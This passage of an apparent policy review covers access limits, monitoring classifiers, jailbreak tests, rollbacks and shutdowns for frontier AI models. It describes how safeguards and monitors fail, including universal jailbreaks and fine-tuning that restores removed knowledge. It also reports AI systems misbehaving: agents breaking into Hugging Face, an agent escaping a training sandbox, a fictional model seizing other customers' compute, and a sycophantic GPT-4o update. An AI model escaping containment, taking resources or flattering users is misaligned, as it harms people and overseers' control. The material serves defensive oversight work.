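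O'Shei argues that restricted access gives a head start to companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the free software those companies depend on face automated bug-finding without the same help. This is partly true of OpenAI's program. An individual maintainer can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers code review, sorting vulnerability reports and checking patches, and the main expenses are a paid plan and a hardware key. But Blue completed only 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and Red is normally closed to individuals, so a lone maintainer who wants to check whether a reported flaw is exploitable may still be refused.

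Developers have also tried other ways to reach small defenders. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program in which approved security firms use the models for clients who never get direct access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities. On October 8 Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. These arrangements seem sensible, since a maintainer can get the results without holding a powerful attack tool. But the maintainer still has to fix the flaws, and Anthropic itself says open-source defenders are severely short of resources.

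Another issue is that developers decide who gets access. When OpenAI judges how much an applicant could do for cybersecurity, its decision affects its own customers and possibly its competitors. A rejected security firm may lose business to an approved one. Publishing the requirements in advance, as Wybitul suggests, would help somewhat, because applicants could tell whether the company had followed its own rules.

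### What control survives under each hosting arrangement

All of these limits assume that users reach the model through something the developer controls. The table compares five common arrangements.

| Where the model runs | Choosing and refusing users | Seeing how people use it | Changing or withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer decides. | The developer can inspect requests, within its privacy terms. | The developer can act at once. |
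| Partner's cloud | The developer and partner share the task. | It depends on their contract and technical setup. | The developer usually needs the partner to act. |
| Customer's own servers | The developer chooses the customer, who chooses the users. | The developer sees what the customer reports. | The customer has to install the change, unless a license expires. |
| User's device | The developer can check an account at installation. | The developer sees little, and nothing while the device is offline. | The developer can send an update, which the user may be able to block. |
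| Open weights | Anyone with a copy can use it. | The developer sees nothing. | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain. |

OpenAI offers Daybreak models through a partner, Amazon, on its Bedrock cloud service for AI models. To ban a customer there effectively, the two companies must agree on who the customer is and which of them acts on a warning. OpenAI formally keeps most of its control, but a slow handover between the companies could matter a lot in an emergency.

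A developer loses more control when the model runs on the customer's own servers. Google has offered Gemini for customers' own data centers since 2025, including ones with no outside connection. Hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies have good reasons to want this. The developer can keep some control by encrypting the weights, using special chips that decrypt them only for approved software, and issuing licenses that expire. These measures prevent copying fairly well, but if no data leaves the building, the developer won't know what the customer asks the model to do.

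When a model runs on a phone or laptop, the attacker may be the device's owner, who has unlimited time to extract the weights. Developers accept this risk partly because the models are small and less capable. That reason weakens as small models improve, so developers should probably reconsider the risk with each generation.

### Building limits into published weights

A license can forbid misuse of published weights, but anyone with suitable hardware can ignore it and fine-tune away the model's refusals. Any protection therefore has to come from the model lacking the information needed for misuse.

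Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a little fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore this knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, instead tested removing text about dangerous biology from the training data before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to select which of those to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

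The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They also withstood the researchers' attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. Protections that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner.

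That is a large improvement, but even the longest attack took little computing power. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so that attack took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One high-end AI chip of 2025 could do this in about nine hours. The experiment ended there, so the protection might withstand more training, but a determined group could train for much longer. The group would also need to collect the text, which might be harder.

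The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An attacker can therefore supply what the training left out by connecting such a model to a search tool. Filtering prevents the model from supplying the knowledge itself, so it helps most where that knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing pathogens and still have a good general model. But if O'Shei is right that finding and exploiting software flaws take the same reasoning, there is no separate body of text to remove, and a model that understands code well enough to repair it will also understand how to break it.

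### How much time access limits buy

An access limit on one model is useful only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using general benchmarks. The lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter, and a break-in that exposed a developer's weights would end it immediately.

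Flynn calls early access an "adaptation window" for defenders. In that time, they need to find the flaws, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. If finding the flaws takes two weeks, fixing them six and installation eight (invented figures), the total is 16 weeks, which is longer than a three-month window. Faster discovery can save at most two of those weeks.

Experience so far is consistent with this. By October 2026, Project Glasswing had been running for six months, twice Epoch AI's average lag. Anthropic said that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Early access to GPT-6 Cyber had more visible results at Mozilla. Riley reports that it turned up 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. Mozilla can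 update Firefox quickly, but a water utility with 20-year-old control equipment may take years to fix its flaws.

Google restricted access to Argon for 13 days, which looks very short by comparison. After October 13, Google no longer limited access to approved users, but the model remained on its servers, so the company could still filter requests and ban users. Anthropic has been more cautious with Mythos. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic said a wider release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

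A few months' delay is a modest benefit, but the burden on most users is also modest, and the limits give defenders a new head start with each generation of models. The case for restriction depends largely on how quickly defenders use that time. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan both argue for getting these tools to defenders widely and fast. A narrow program that admits only large firms protects the model better but leaves much of the head start unused.

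### When the customer distrusts the supplier

The limits discussed so far guard against dangerous users by keeping the developer in control, but the US Department of Defense sees that control as a danger in itself. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, in effect a contract term limiting use. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the designation was on hold.

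On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling concerned the government's motive, so it doesn't settle whether a supplier's influence is dangerous. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

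The worry is reasonable whatever one thinks of this designation. A supplier that can tighten a filter or withdraw a model in an emergency can also do so while a customer depends on it, whether by mistake, under political pressure or because it disagrees with the customer about a mission. A hospital or power company could have the same concern, especially about a supplier in another country.

The customer can reduce this risk by running a fixed version on its own servers. It then gives up quick repairs if someone discovers a dangerous fault, and the supplier can no longer see how people use the model. The supplier still has some influence, because any behavior from its training comes with the weights. A contract could, for example, let the supplier send urgent safety fixes but require notice and the customer's consent for other changes. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts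 as urgent.

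## Monitoring systems in use

Access limits determine who can use a model, but the developer still has to monitor what those people do with it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that developers apply at the deployment level. Monitoring matters most for widely available models, because the developer knows almost nothing about most of their users.

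### One conversation through the pipeline

When a user asks a hosted model for help making a nerve agent, the developer's servers record the request, the answer and the account. How long the record is kept depends on the developer, the product and the customer's contract. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

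While the model writes its answer, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) scores the exchange. Nearly all exchanges score low, and those answers go out without further review. If the score is high, a slower and more accurate classifier examines the exchange and either lets the answer continue or stops it.

A stopped answer doesn't necessarily lead to human review. At Anthropic, employees cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The reviewer has to judge whether the user is a chemistry student, a novelist or someone dangerous, and the account's other requests are often the best evidence. Human review may help less if reviewers see the classifier's verdict first, because, as Bengio and colleagues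 note, people who oversee automated systems tend to trust them too much (automation bias).

The developer then chooses a response. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* lists a warning, a temporary reduction in access and a ban as options for a user who keeps making requests that the filter blocks. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* adds a milder option, changing the model's instructions mid-conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This seems a good response to an uncertain case, since an honest user flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps the account.

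### Blocking an answer and finding a pattern

In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic distinguishes real-time classifiers from offline monitoring. A real-time classifier can prevent harm, but it must return a result within seconds and usually processes only one conversation. Offline monitoring can take days and compare many conversations, but by then the user already has the answers.

Some misuse is visible only to the slower kind of review. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or defrauding advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same either way. Their method has a model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, so that a reviewer can see the pattern across them. The researchers describe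 the method as early research. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which several requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous conversations are rare, so even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The first screen catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check then keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. (All these figures are invented.)

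| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Left after the first screen | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Left after the second check | 9 | about 100 |

After the first screen, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. After the second, it is about one in 12.

In general, let b be the base rate (the share of all conversations that are dangerous), s the share of dangerous conversations that the system flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then

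share of alarms that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When dangerous conversations are very rare, this is close to b × s / f. Raising s from 95% to 100% increases the share by only about a twentieth, while cutting f to a tenth of its value makes the share almost ten times larger. A developer who wants useful alarms should usually reduce false alarms first.

The second check makes human review practical. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, 10,000 alarms a day would require about 208 people working eight-hour shifts, while 109 would require two or three. However, adding the second check also increases the number of dangerous conversations missed from one every two days to about one a day.

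The developer can catch more by lowering the first threshold. Suppose the screen then flags 99% of dangerous conversations and 1% of harmless ones. After the second check, reviewers get about 9.4 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. The developer needs about 19 more reviewers on every shift to catch one more dangerous conversation every two or three days. The extra reviewers may well be worth it if the conversation could lead to a chemical attack, but not if it would lead to spam, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different kinds of misuse.

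These calculations assume that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If the developer trained both checks on the same examples, the second may well flag the same chemistry lecture that the first flagged by mistake. If the second check kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would get 1,000 of them a day.

The developer also doesn't know how many dangerous conversations there are. To find the ones the checks miss, reviewers have to read conversations that raised no alarm. If one in 10 million of these is dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 30 million, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one (the rule of three). Detection rates like the 95% given earlier therefore have to come from staged misuse, and the rate for real misuse could be quite different.

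The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. Many developers would accept blocking 10,000 harmless answers a day, since this affects one conversation in 1,000. Banning 10,000 accounts a day on the same evidence would be indefensible because nearly all of their owners are innocent.

The developer can get better evidence for a ban by counting each user's flags over time. Suppose the 10 million daily conversations come from a million users with 10 each. In 30 days a harmless user has 300 conversations and collects 0.3 flags on average. If false flags are random, only about 16 of the million users will collect five or more, whereas someone who makes ten dangerous requests almost certainly will. False flags aren't random, however, and a toxicologist might collect five in a morning. Counts are therefore useful for choosing which accounts a person should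 review, but they don't justify automatic bans. Counting also doesn't stop a user who asks once and gets the answer.

### How well real-time classifiers work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for two generations of real-time classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) summarizes the January 2025 paper on the first generation. The company wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, for what content to allow (such as recipes for mustard) and what to forbid (such as recipes for mustard gas). Claude then generated many sample requests and answers of both kinds, in several languages and styles, and the researchers used these to train one classifier for requests and another for answers.

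In a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safety training, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, equivalent to 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

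People did better than the machine-written attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get the system to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 serious participants, who held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a single approach that worked on all eight, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak. The trial tested real-time blocking without the offline review that is supposed to back it up. Anthropic kept the classifiers fixed throughout, whereas in normal operation it could have looked for users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness.

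*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The classifier now reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless alone. The system also now has two stages. A screen that uses very little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Whether the system refuses depends on their combined score.

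| Measure | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful attempts stopped | About 95% of those that got past Claude's own training | No comparable figure |
| Serious weaknesses that human testers found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 points added in 2025; 0.073% in total when measured again for the 2026 paper | 0.05% in total |
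| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The successor's clearest improvement is the reduction in computation reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In an intermediate version, the first screen accounted for about 77% of the computation because it had to examine everything, even though the second classifier needed more computation each time it ran. The final version's first screen reuses calculations the main model has already made, so it adds almost no computation.

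The refusal rate probably fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05%). When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%. Measured against that version, the drop is about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

The evidence that the successor is harder to beat is encouraging but thin. At the older system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same small chance of finding one, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Experts outside the reward program found some for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

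At the successor's rate, 10 million conversations a day would produce 5,000 refusals. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 104 full-time reviewers. Even with a classifier this selective, the developer can't send every refusal to a person, so it needs a further step, such as counting flags per account, to decide which ones a person should review.

Both generations focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a developer can describe fairly precisely what to forbid. Similar results seem less likely for fraud, because a message asking a customer to update payment details may be a scam or a routine reminder.

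Developers also monitor what agents do on their own initiative, which can require much more compute. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run the models). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

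### Watching whole populations of use

A classifier detects only the kinds of misuse it was trained to detect. Developers look at use in aggregate to discover others. Clifford points out that software can report on broad patterns of misuse without company staff reading individuals' conversations. Anthropic introduced Clio for this purpose in 2024 and has since added the layered summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe.

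These summaries are suited to detecting misuse that is new and common. If requests for fake invoices rise from 50 a week to 5,000, a summary can show the increase without identifying any users. But it would probably not show 10 dangerous conversations among 10 million. A group small enough to make those conversations stand out might also be small enough to identify the people in it, so a stronger privacy rule makes rare misuse harder to detect.

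Developers publish some of the misuse they find. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months. It ranged from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which could involve agents acting destructively on their own. Some attackers used credentials stolen or misappropriated from business customers. A stolen login passes access checks, so the developer may notice it only because the account starts behaving differently. The announcement gives no counts, so it is hard to tell whether misuse was rising or Anthropic was getting better at finding it. Such reports also omit any misuse the developer failed to detect.

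Developers learn of some cases their monitoring misses from outside sources. OpenAI lists support tickets, public reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. Anthropic pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and ways around its safeguards, and rewards people who report universal jailbreaks. Complaints are probably most useful for finding malfunctions, which users have a reason to report. Someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain, and the victim may not know that AI was involved.

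Developers also need to notice drift, which is gradual change in the system's behavior or in what people use it for. They can detect changes in behavior by sending the system the same requests every week and comparing the answers. For changes in use, they can sample real conversations and compare the mix of uses with the one they tested. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the categories in its safety tests after launch to evaluate how the model performs in real use and adjust safeguards.

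A small random sample is often enough to detect a change in how a system is used. In the earlier example, agent tasks grew from a thousandth of the company's tests to a tenth of its traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 100 agent tasks instead of the one expected from the tests. A small change in the rate of a rare failure is much harder to detect. If the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. A company that samples its traffic can learn quickly that its tests no longer match real use, even when it can't yet tell whether the system has become less safe. Whether it has to repeat the tests depends on which operating assumptions are no longer true.

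### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI says the risks of harmful manipulation may be best addressed through measures such as monitoring after deployment, rather than through tests before release. Its governance framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and election interference. The company calls its approach exploratory.

A test can measure how persuasive a model's article is, but a persuasive article about a tax proposal is legitimate. It becomes part of an influence operation when someone publishes a thousand versions under false names. A developer might detect this from a cluster of accounts that request the same argument in many voices.

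Monitoring can detect an operation only after it has begun. The developer also sees the requests but not where the text ends up, so a campaign can look like an advertising agency's work. Investigators would also need evidence from social networks, which is presumably why OpenAI reviews activity outside its own platform too. Monitoring seems necessary for this risk, but there is still a case for testing how persuasive a model is before release.

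### Privacy and customers who allow no records

Finding patterns over days requires a record of what people said, and many business customers have contracts that forbid keeping one. Under zero data retention, the developer checks each request as it comes in and then discards it. This allows real-time blocking but rules out most offline review. Law firms, banks and drug companies have strong reasons to want zero data retention, including rules about who may see certain documents.

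Anthropic's 30-day rule ended this arrangement for its most capable models. The company argued that it has to keep requests long enough to compare them, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

The case for keeping records is fairly strong, but an employee might read them, and a store of conversations can also attract thieves and court orders. The rule also exposed every affected customer's records to catch a very small number of wrongdoers. But exempting these customers entirely would leave a gap for attackers, since a thief with a bank's login would also get the bank's exemption.

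OpenAI chose to keep the exemption. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 19, 2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluated each interaction separately, and previews Private Safety Processing, a system to connect those interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), either the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. One exception predates the new system. The Next Web notes that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

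Anthropic moved in the same direction in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. A customer can store the traffic records in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts straight to the customer. Anthropic planned to phase in the scheme from the fall, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on two of its most capable models until the scheme was ready. Until then, Anthropic presumably could do little to detect patterns over time in those customers' traffic, although it had described such detection as necessary three months earlier.

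Both designs let a developer look for patterns without its staff reading the conversations, but each has a drawback. If OpenAI gets only a narrow signal, its investigators have less evidence for deciding whether an alarm is false. Keeping a separate store for each customer may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack that uses stolen logins from several companies.

### Who acts on an alert

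Monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on what it finds. Under Anthropic's scheme, that job can fall to the customer, which now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious behavior by employees, and they know better than Anthropic what the bank's staff should be doing. The arrangement should work well for a stolen login or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to stop both. It works badly if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse, because the alert then goes to the people it concerns.

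Even a well-meaning customer may find it hard to stay attentive. At the rates in the earlier example, a bank with 100,000 conversations a day would get about one false alarm a day after both checks and a real alarm about every 11 days. One person could review these in a few minutes a day, but a reviewer who has dismissed ten alarms in a row may not look carefully at the next one. Most customers are smaller and would wait much longer for a real case. A developer could test for this by sending occasional practice alerts, as security teams do with fake phishing emails, and measuring how long customers take to respond.

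## Restricting, rolling back and shutting down a released system

When an alert turns out to be real, someone has to decide how much of the system to withdraw, and from whom. The response can range from banning one account to withdrawing the model from everyone. O'Brien and colleagues sort these deployment corrections into five kinds, which a developer can combine.

| Correction | What the developer can do | Incident it suits |
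|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups, or cut access down to a list of approved customers | A few people misuse the system, or attackers are hard to tell apart from the general public |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, outputs, users or applications | The harm grows with volume, as with mass-produced propaganda |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs, end sessions early, withdraw fine-tuning, or reduce how far an agent can act alone | One ability causes the harm, such as writing malware |
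| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, withdraw tools, or offer only versions narrowed to one task | The system is safe enough for most work but too unreliable for, say, a power station |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model and perhaps earlier versions, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it | The harm is severe and narrower limits don't contain it, or nobody knows the cause |

Companies have already used several of these measures. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and took offline a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Google switched off its image generator's ability to depict people, and the repair took months, according to Information Matters (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It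 then decided whether each workload could safely resume.

Even a strict restriction can fail to prevent the harm it is meant to address. An hourly usage limit slows a propaganda campaign but doesn't prevent a single answer that explains how to make a virus more contagious. Restricting access to approved customers can also fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, criminals use a leaked model to find ways around another company's filters. That company considers keeping approved customers online, but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts too, and withdraws its model from everyone.

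### Who decides, and on what trigger

O'Brien and colleagues adapt four stages from incident response in cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up.

1. **Preparation.** The company lists the ways its system could cause serious harm, sets a trigger for each, and records who may order which correction. For example, the trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to customers with safety-critical uses, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.
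2. **Monitoring.** An analyst who confirms an alert passes it to the head of the security operations center, a team that watches for attacks around the clock. The head can take it to the company's chief information security officer.
3. **Execution.** The company first contains the harm, for instance by disabling an account. It then removes the cause, which may mean retraining the model and checking that the repair hasn't created new faults. It also warns government agencies and any competitors whose models could have the same weakness.
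4. **Follow-up.** The company decides whether the system may return, ideally after outsiders have tested the repair. It notifies customers, considers compensation, and works out why its planning missed the danger.

O'Brien and colleagues want each company to put in writing who has the authority to restrict a model, but they don't recommend how to divide it. A company could share it widely, as Toyota did by letting any worker on the production line pull a cord to stop the line. Sharing the authority makes it more likely that someone will act in time, but also that someone will act by mistake. If 50 employees can each shut a system down, and each does so wrongly once in ten years, the company will average five needless shutdowns a year. It could reasonably let many people order a short pause but require a senior manager to extend it.

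Some failures do their damage before people can meet to decide what to do. In 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. An automatic trigger can respond in time, but only to what it measures. In another of the fictional cases, a model hijacks other customers' requests at night to get more computing power for a task. At first about 15% of its answers are irrelevant to the question, and an hour later about 30% are. Only a tenth of these irrelevant answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, because software uses the rest. The company's automatic trigger is set at 3% unsatisfactory answers. If that means 3% of all answers, it takes effect only when about 30% are irrelevant, even if every person who sees an irrelevant answer reports it.

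The automatic limit then cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who still get wrong answers to about 15% of their requests. By 5 a.m. the night team has concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without them. The case shows that when the fault is in the model, an approved list has the drawback of leaving it in use by the customers who most need reliable answers.

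Published policies seem vaguer about restricting models than about expanding their use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined developers' public safety frameworks and other documents into a description of a typical company that uses AI agents internally. It found a named decision-maker who could expand a deployment but none who could contract it. The documents also left open who could pause or restrict a model. Companies may well have people with these powers and not disclose them.

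### What customers fall back on

Shutting down a model can itself be dangerous if a hospital or an emergency service relies on it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a fallback with these customers in advance. The customer might stay on a list of approved users who keep access, move to an earlier model, switch to ordinary software, or hand the work to people.

Each of these fallbacks can fail. An earlier model may accept less text at once, so requests that worked with the newer model may be too long for it. Human operators can take over only if the customer still employs enough of them. For example, a call center where AI answers nine calls in ten would need ten times its present staff. For some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be better to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

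Contracts can also discourage a safety shutdown. If a developer promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A one-day shutdown would far exceed that limit, and the penalties would push the company to bring back a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a clause that permits deployment corrections and makes exceptions to availability promises. The clause protects the developer from a claim, but it doesn't help the hospital if its fallback fails.

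### What a rollback has to restore

The behavior users see depends on the model and everything around it, so a fault can come from any part or from how two parts interact. A company may have to restore at least five components to bring back the old behavior.

| Component | What can happen if the company restores the other components but not this one |
|---|---|
| Model version | A fault that came from training remains. |
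| System instructions (standing text that the developer adds to each conversation) | Instructions written to restrain the new model make the old one behave oddly. |
| Filters | A filter adjusted to the new model blocks the old model's normal answers, or misses its bad ones. |
| Tools | The old model calls a tool in a format that the tool no longer accepts. |
| Stored memory | The old model reads notes and answers that the faulty one left behind, and continues in the same way. |

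With two versions of each of the five components, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The company has probably tested only two of them thoroughly, the complete old system and the complete new one. If it rolls back only the model, it runs one of the other 30.

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained for about six weeks that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate product changes. Developers who used the model directly through the programming interface were unaffected, so restoring an older model would not have fixed the problem. Users reported such different symptoms because the changes reached them at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

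One of the three faults was a bug in how the program cleared stored context. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again at every later turn. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in a blog post on Anthropic's account.

The software that runs a model can also cause problems. In August 2025, an update to that software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, and Anthropic rolled the update back. Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. A customer who saw the same version number throughout could easily have assumed that nothing had changed.

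A company that rolls back a model shouldn't always restore the rest of the old system with it. If engineers updated a filter last week to block a newly discovered attack, restoring the old filter would make the system vulnerable to that attack again. They need to run the old model with the new filter, a combination they may not have tested. A sensible precaution is to keep the previous model ready to run and regularly test it with the current security fixes.

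### How a gradual rollout limits the damage

A company can limit the damage from a faulty version by releasing it to a small share of users first. Suppose that people use a system 100 million times a day, and a new version causes a serious fault once in 100,000 uses. The company recognizes the problem after three faults and needs another 2.5 hours to stop the new version. (OpenAI took that long to stop an internal agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports. The other figures are invented.)

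| | Full release | 1% rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average time until the third fault | about 4 minutes | about 7 hours |
| Further faults before the company stops the version | about 104 | about 1 |
| Total faults | about 107 | about 4 |

The first three faults happen either way, so the whole saving comes from the reaction time. In general, if N is the number of uses per day, r the share that goes to the new version, p the fault rate and t the reaction time in days, then

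further faults = N × r × p × t

Halving the reaction time therefore prevents as many faults as halving the share. If the company could stop a full release within five minutes, it would have only three or four more faults, nearly as few as with the slow rollout. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, puts the time to halt a model's output at no more than 35 seconds from a decision to intervene. This figure applies to OpenAI's internal research workloads, not to products such as ChatGPT.

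Deciding to intervene often takes longer than intervening. If a full release produces 1,000 faults a day and users take two days to report them, 2,000 faults occur in that time, compared with 20 in a 1% rollout. Gradual rollout is therefore most valuable for faults that people are slow to notice.

A staged rollout can also make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose the 1% stage lasts a day and nobody sees a fault in a million uses. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a fault rate of up to 3 in a million, which would mean up to 300 faults a day after full release. The company should therefore raise the share in several steps and keep watching for faults at each one. A random 1% of users may also include few of the attackers who will eventually test the system hardest. And if the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, the 1% stage leaves 99% of use exposed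 to that fault.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives a fairly candid account of the mistake.

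The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

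Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behavior, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favorable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

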